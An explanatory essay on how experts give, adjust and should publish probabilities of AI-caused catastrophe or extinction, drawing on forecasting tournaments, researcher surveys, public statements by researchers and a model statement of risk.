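The numbers are invented but consistent, because a 40% chance of moving to 45% and a 60% chance of moving to 20% average out at 30%. The statement is too long for a headline, so she should also offer journalists a short version, such as "a 30% chance by the end of 2030". If they print only that, readers will still have a probability and a deadline, and nobody will be able to say in 2028 that she promised AGI for 2027.

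## Giving and judging a probability of AI catastrophe

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, readers will learn very little about who forecast well. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2050 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If people are still here in 2051, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.11 (99.9% divided by 90%). A reader who had trusted them equally should be about 53% confident in the second, but most people will say that the first was wrong.

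Forecasters of AI capabilities can check some of their predictions every few months, but reputation is almost the only check on a forecast of extinction. In the consensus penalty formula, a forecaster weighs accuracy against the penalty for disagreeing with the consensus. If nobody will ever score her forecast, she gets no reward for accuracy, and if she cared only about her reputation, she would publish whatever her audience wanted to hear. Most people also care about the truth and about what governments do with their numbers, but no score will ever correct them if they shift their estimates slightly to please their audience.

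### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton usually gives a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades, the figure quoted in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* In a 2024 interview he said he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt to AI development. He said he doesn't usually give the higher figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10–20% takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows.

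Hinton's higher figure is his own view, and the lower one is his view adjusted for other people's opinions. Honest deference can create a large gap between two such figures. Suppose a forecaster's own view is 50% and her colleagues' is 5%. The simple average is 27.5%. Another common method is to average the log-odds. Her odds are 1 to 1 and her colleagues' are 1 to 19, and the square root of their product is 1 to 4.4, or about 19%. This method gives more weight to figures near 0% or 100% than the simple average does.

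| Weight on the colleagues' 5% | Simple average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 39% | 32% |
| One half | 27.5% | 19% |
| Three quarters | 16% | 10% |

Someone who puts the probability at 50% based on her own evidence can therefore end up in Hinton's usual range by giving her colleagues' estimates between half and three quarters of the weight.

A forecaster who was afraid of looking extreme could publish the same numbers as one who was deferring to colleagues. With a consensus of 5% and equal weight on accuracy and conformity, the penalty formula also gives 27.5%. Hinton's explanation fits either motive, but he can't have been very afraid of looking extreme, since he gave the higher figure in a recorded interview. For other forecasters, it would help to know what they say in private. A forecaster who is deferring should give the same adjusted number in private, and should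 raise it if she learns that her colleagues have never studied the question.

Deference can also hide agreement. If everyone in a group privately believed 50% but thought the others believed 5%, they might all publish 19%. Each would then see the others' estimates of 19% and feel that they had been right to lower their own.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough attempt to get experts to agree on these probabilities. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks, put them in teams, and paid them for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The table gives median forecasts for AI from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survive. The last two rows cover the fifth of each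 group who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts best at predicting others | 3% | 0.24% |

Few participants on either side changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They argued in written threads with people they knew only by username, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

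Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions once there was little danger of an embarrassing result. The pattern in the forecasts is consistent with exaggeration but isn't strong evidence of it, because honest forecasters would produce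 it too if they thought that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more powerful AI won't be.

Readers also can't settle the matter by trusting the forecasters with better records. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, it found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

### Whether reciprocal scoring rewards consensus

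The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for distant events they used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). It divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to research the question carefully and reach the right answer, her best strategy is to do the same. In an experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and both did better than people with no incentive to be accurate.

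That version rewards consensus when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. If she believes 30% and expects the other group's median to be 1%, she should write 1%. Karger and Monrad's team anticipated this problem and argued that there is little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. They also considered a forecaster who has evidence the others might miss. If each of the 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so she can safely rely on it in her forecast.

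Neither reply helps much with an outcome that people find absurd. The other team has probably already read the argument for AI extinction and decided it was silly. And a good record on elections or oil prices doesn't show that someone is unbiased about an event unlike any they have been scored on.

The tournament avoided the worst of this problem by asking for two answers. Participants gave their own probability and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say, and the reciprocal score depended on the predictions. A participant could give 30% as her own probability and predict 1% for the others without losing money, but the score didn't reward her for reporting her own probability honestly.

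Reciprocal scoring favors consensus views if readers later treat a high score as a reason to believe someone's own forecast. High scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar says this would justify giving lower estimates more weight if the score also predicts long-range accuracy, which nobody knows yet. She also notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. People who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, but this doesn't show that they misjudged the risk from AI.

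A repeat of the tournament would have another problem, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Participants could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen them.

### What surveys of AI researchers find

The figure people quote most often comes from a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. For the mean to be that high, the more worried half must have averaged at least 27%.

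These answers were anonymous to the public, so they are a rough test of whether researchers hide their fears. If most researchers privately expected disaster and kept quiet to protect their reputations, the median answer should have been far above 5%. The survey suggests that the typical researcher was not very worried, though a substantial minority were.

Non-response may have raised the figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had read the questions and declined to take part because many were asked from the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. AI Impacts' invitation didn't mention risk, but sceptics could still have quit after seeing the questions.

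Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher could honestly give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something she thinks is certain to happen, such as misinformation.

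Even the format in which people are asked to give a probability can change their estimate. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that people asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. The format probably affects experts with settled opinions less, but the organisers hadn't tested this.

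More recent surveys show more concern, though their questions were different. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed an expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if it is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if it can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could reasonably want to slow down, so this result doesn't show what probability those researchers would give, but it does mean that supporting a slowdown no longer makes a researcher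 an outlier.

### Pressure from both sides

The same probability of AI catastrophe can seem reckless to one audience and complacent to another. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bewildered experts, and that they would call someone an optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousandth of hers.

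Much of the evidence that people understate their fears comes from those who want them to speak up. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest claim was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had apparently misjudged which outcomes he would find absurd. One dinner doesn't show how often this happens, and some people have suggested to Soares that politicians are just saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

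Among people who work on AI safety, giving a low probability of catastrophe may be more embarrassing than giving a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI disaster, seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. They offer no data, but groups in which a low number would stand out are easy to find. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question much like AI Impacts' was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. In the discussion under his essay, Soares wrote that he doesn't think most people who have studied the issue consider the danger really small. Another commenter named a well-known sceptic whom he remembered putting it at about 1%. A researcher who believed the probability was 1% might reasonably worry that people would conclude from her number that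 she hadn't studied the issue.

People also accuse AI companies of using warnings as advertising, since warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, disputed this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that, if anything, executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible.

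Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained anything from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had only two months left to wait. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right about the risk. He also didn't give a probability, and "could kill us all" is consistent with 1% or 70%.

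According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That period is longer than Coxon's, so his estimate supports a weaker claim than readers may have thought. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligent AI safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Saying this is unlikely to impress customers, which makes the marketing explanation less convincing in his case.

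Other researchers then spoke up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The table adds two higher figures collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)

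| Forecaster | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (usual figure) | 10–20% | Three decades | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | A decade | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Not given | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These numbers are hard to compare. If Williams thought there was an 80% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 5%, his overall figure would be 18%. The numbers also aren't independent, since many of these people read the same arguments and know one another. Several spoke within days, after Coxon's post had made speaking much easier. A reader who counted the numbers as separate pieces of evidence would make the same mistake as the investors in an information cascade.

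Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely discuss odds of 10% or 20%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in its headline that the resignation had brought AI risk to public attention.

Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks, who also backed Coxon, were still working at Anthropic when they spoke. But Fortune notes that the company has long presented itself as the most concerned about safety. An employee there probably risks less by giving a high probability than someone at a company that plays down the danger, and employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking may never speak publicly.

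Warnings can also create legal risk. If executives say their technology could threaten humanity, anyone who sues the company can quote them, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer silence. But silence has risks too, because if something goes wrong, plaintiffs could accuse the company of hiding a danger it knew about.

### Candour and credibility

Soares argues that people who fear AI should say so plainly, because listeners copy the speaker's attitude and will treat the idea as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour had made a harsher version of this argument in their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused researchers of dishonesty for publicly asking for less than they thought necessary.

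The usual reply is that a researcher who sounds extreme will lose the credibility she needs to get anything done. Soares and a friend had this disagreement over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on AI developers. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought a slightly milder one might have become law. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry because its supporters wouldn't say they were worried about extinction. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

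Soares's better evidence is the reception of his book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, and five of them praised it strongly. This suggests that blunt warnings can win over serious people, but someone who dislikes a book is likely to decline to comment rather than criticise it. Most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private, which suggests they still expected a penalty for agreeing publicly.

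One reply to Soares objected that it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid and stop telling her their real objections. Soares answered that he meant people should name the problem they actually see, and that they could do so politely. On this reading, his advice applies equally to someone who thinks the risk is 1%, who should say so even to a room full of people who think it is 50%.

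Understating a probability to stay credible also damages other people's forecasts. Suppose half of the researchers who say 10% believe it, and the other half believe 50% but think it sounds too extreme. A policymaker who works this out should treat every "10%" as 30%, which leaves the honest researchers no way to tell him 10%. A policymaker who only finds out later may stop trusting all of them. A researcher who wants to protect her credibility can choose which arguments to lead with and which policies to propose first, without changing her number.

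### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore probability estimates of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with records of smaller ones. Extinction from AI has no similar past events or reliable theory to base an estimate on, so they regard the estimates as guesses. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, which a guess doesn't provide.

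They also argue that even an excellent record wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that reliably showing which forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts using the logarithmic score and around a trillion using the Brier score, far more than anyone could make in a career.

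They are less convincing when they say that scoring rules encourage a forecaster whose estimate spans a wide range to report the high end. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. A proper scoring rule encourages her to report the average, about 5%, as they acknowledge in a footnote. She should act on that figure even though it may look high, because there is an even chance that she faces the 10% risk.

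In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI. This works for capabilities and near-term harms, but the tournament provided no evidence that it helps with extinction. A commenter on the original essay made the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably make it worse.

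Governments will have to act on some view of the risk even if they refuse to write it down. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12% are both well above that, so a government needn't decide which group is right. If the measure costs $500 billion, the threshold is 5%, and the decision depends on which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which is sound advice for the $10 billion measure. A government would want a much better reason than a median estimate to adopt the $500 billion one.

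### Signing a statement together

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The introduction says that it can be hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this.

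A joint statement can work even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers are each willing to speak as long as the other nine do. Left to themselves, all ten stay silent. If an organiser collects their names and publishes them together, all ten speak and nobody has to go first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, gave a similar reason for signing it. He said it would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too.

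The 2023 statement seems to have made the subject more respectable among experts. Soares advises people to mention that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share their concern, and the statement's list of signatories makes that much easier. But the statement can't be the only cause, because Hinton had left Google to warn about AI earlier in the month it came out, and ChatGPT had already made the subject more prominent.

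Its effect on the public was smaller. By March 2026, people had largely stopped discussing the end of the world and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Six months later, the researchers' odds were still new to millions of people.

The statement also did nothing to reduce the reputational risk of giving an honest probability. It contained no number, so someone who put extinction at 1% could sign next to someone who put it at 90%. That is why so many people could agree to it, and why a reader can't tell how worried any of them were. An organiser could fix this by asking each signatory for a probability and publishing the answers together, without names. A researcher whose estimate was 40% or 0.5% would then find out whether it was as unusual as she feared.

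### A model statement of risk

A forecaster who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe should choose an event that would leave people to check it. She should also say whether her number allows for new safety rules, since that alone could explain a large difference between her and someone like Williams. A researcher might publish something like this in December 2026:

> I define an AI catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period. I give this an 8% chance of happening by the end of 2050, allowing for the safety rules I expect governments to adopt. I would say 20% on my own evidence alone, but well-informed people I disagree with say about 3%, and I have given the two views equal weight. I want to be judged on the 8%. I worry mainly because companies are building systems they can't reliably control and competition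 discourages them from stopping. I am hopeful mainly because smaller accidents may frighten governments into acting, and because killing hundreds of millions of people is difficult. I give a 20% chance that by the end of 2031 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If that happens, I will raise the 8% to 12%. Otherwise I will lower it to 7%. I work for an AI company and own shares in it, and it did not review this statement.

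The numbers are again invented but consistent. Averaging the log-odds of 20% and 3% gives 8%, and a 20% chance of moving to 12% balances an 80% chance of moving to 7%. The nearer event comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, so this researcher is slightly more worried than the typical expert about the near future as well.

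If 2031 passes without such an event, critics will have fair grounds to say she was too worried about accidents. They will have only slight grounds to say the same about catastrophe, so she lowers that figure by only one point. A sceptic can use the same form. If the sceptic's own estimate is 0.1% and she gives equal weight to people who say 3%, she should publish about 0.6%, which she may find harder to admit to her colleagues than 0.1%.
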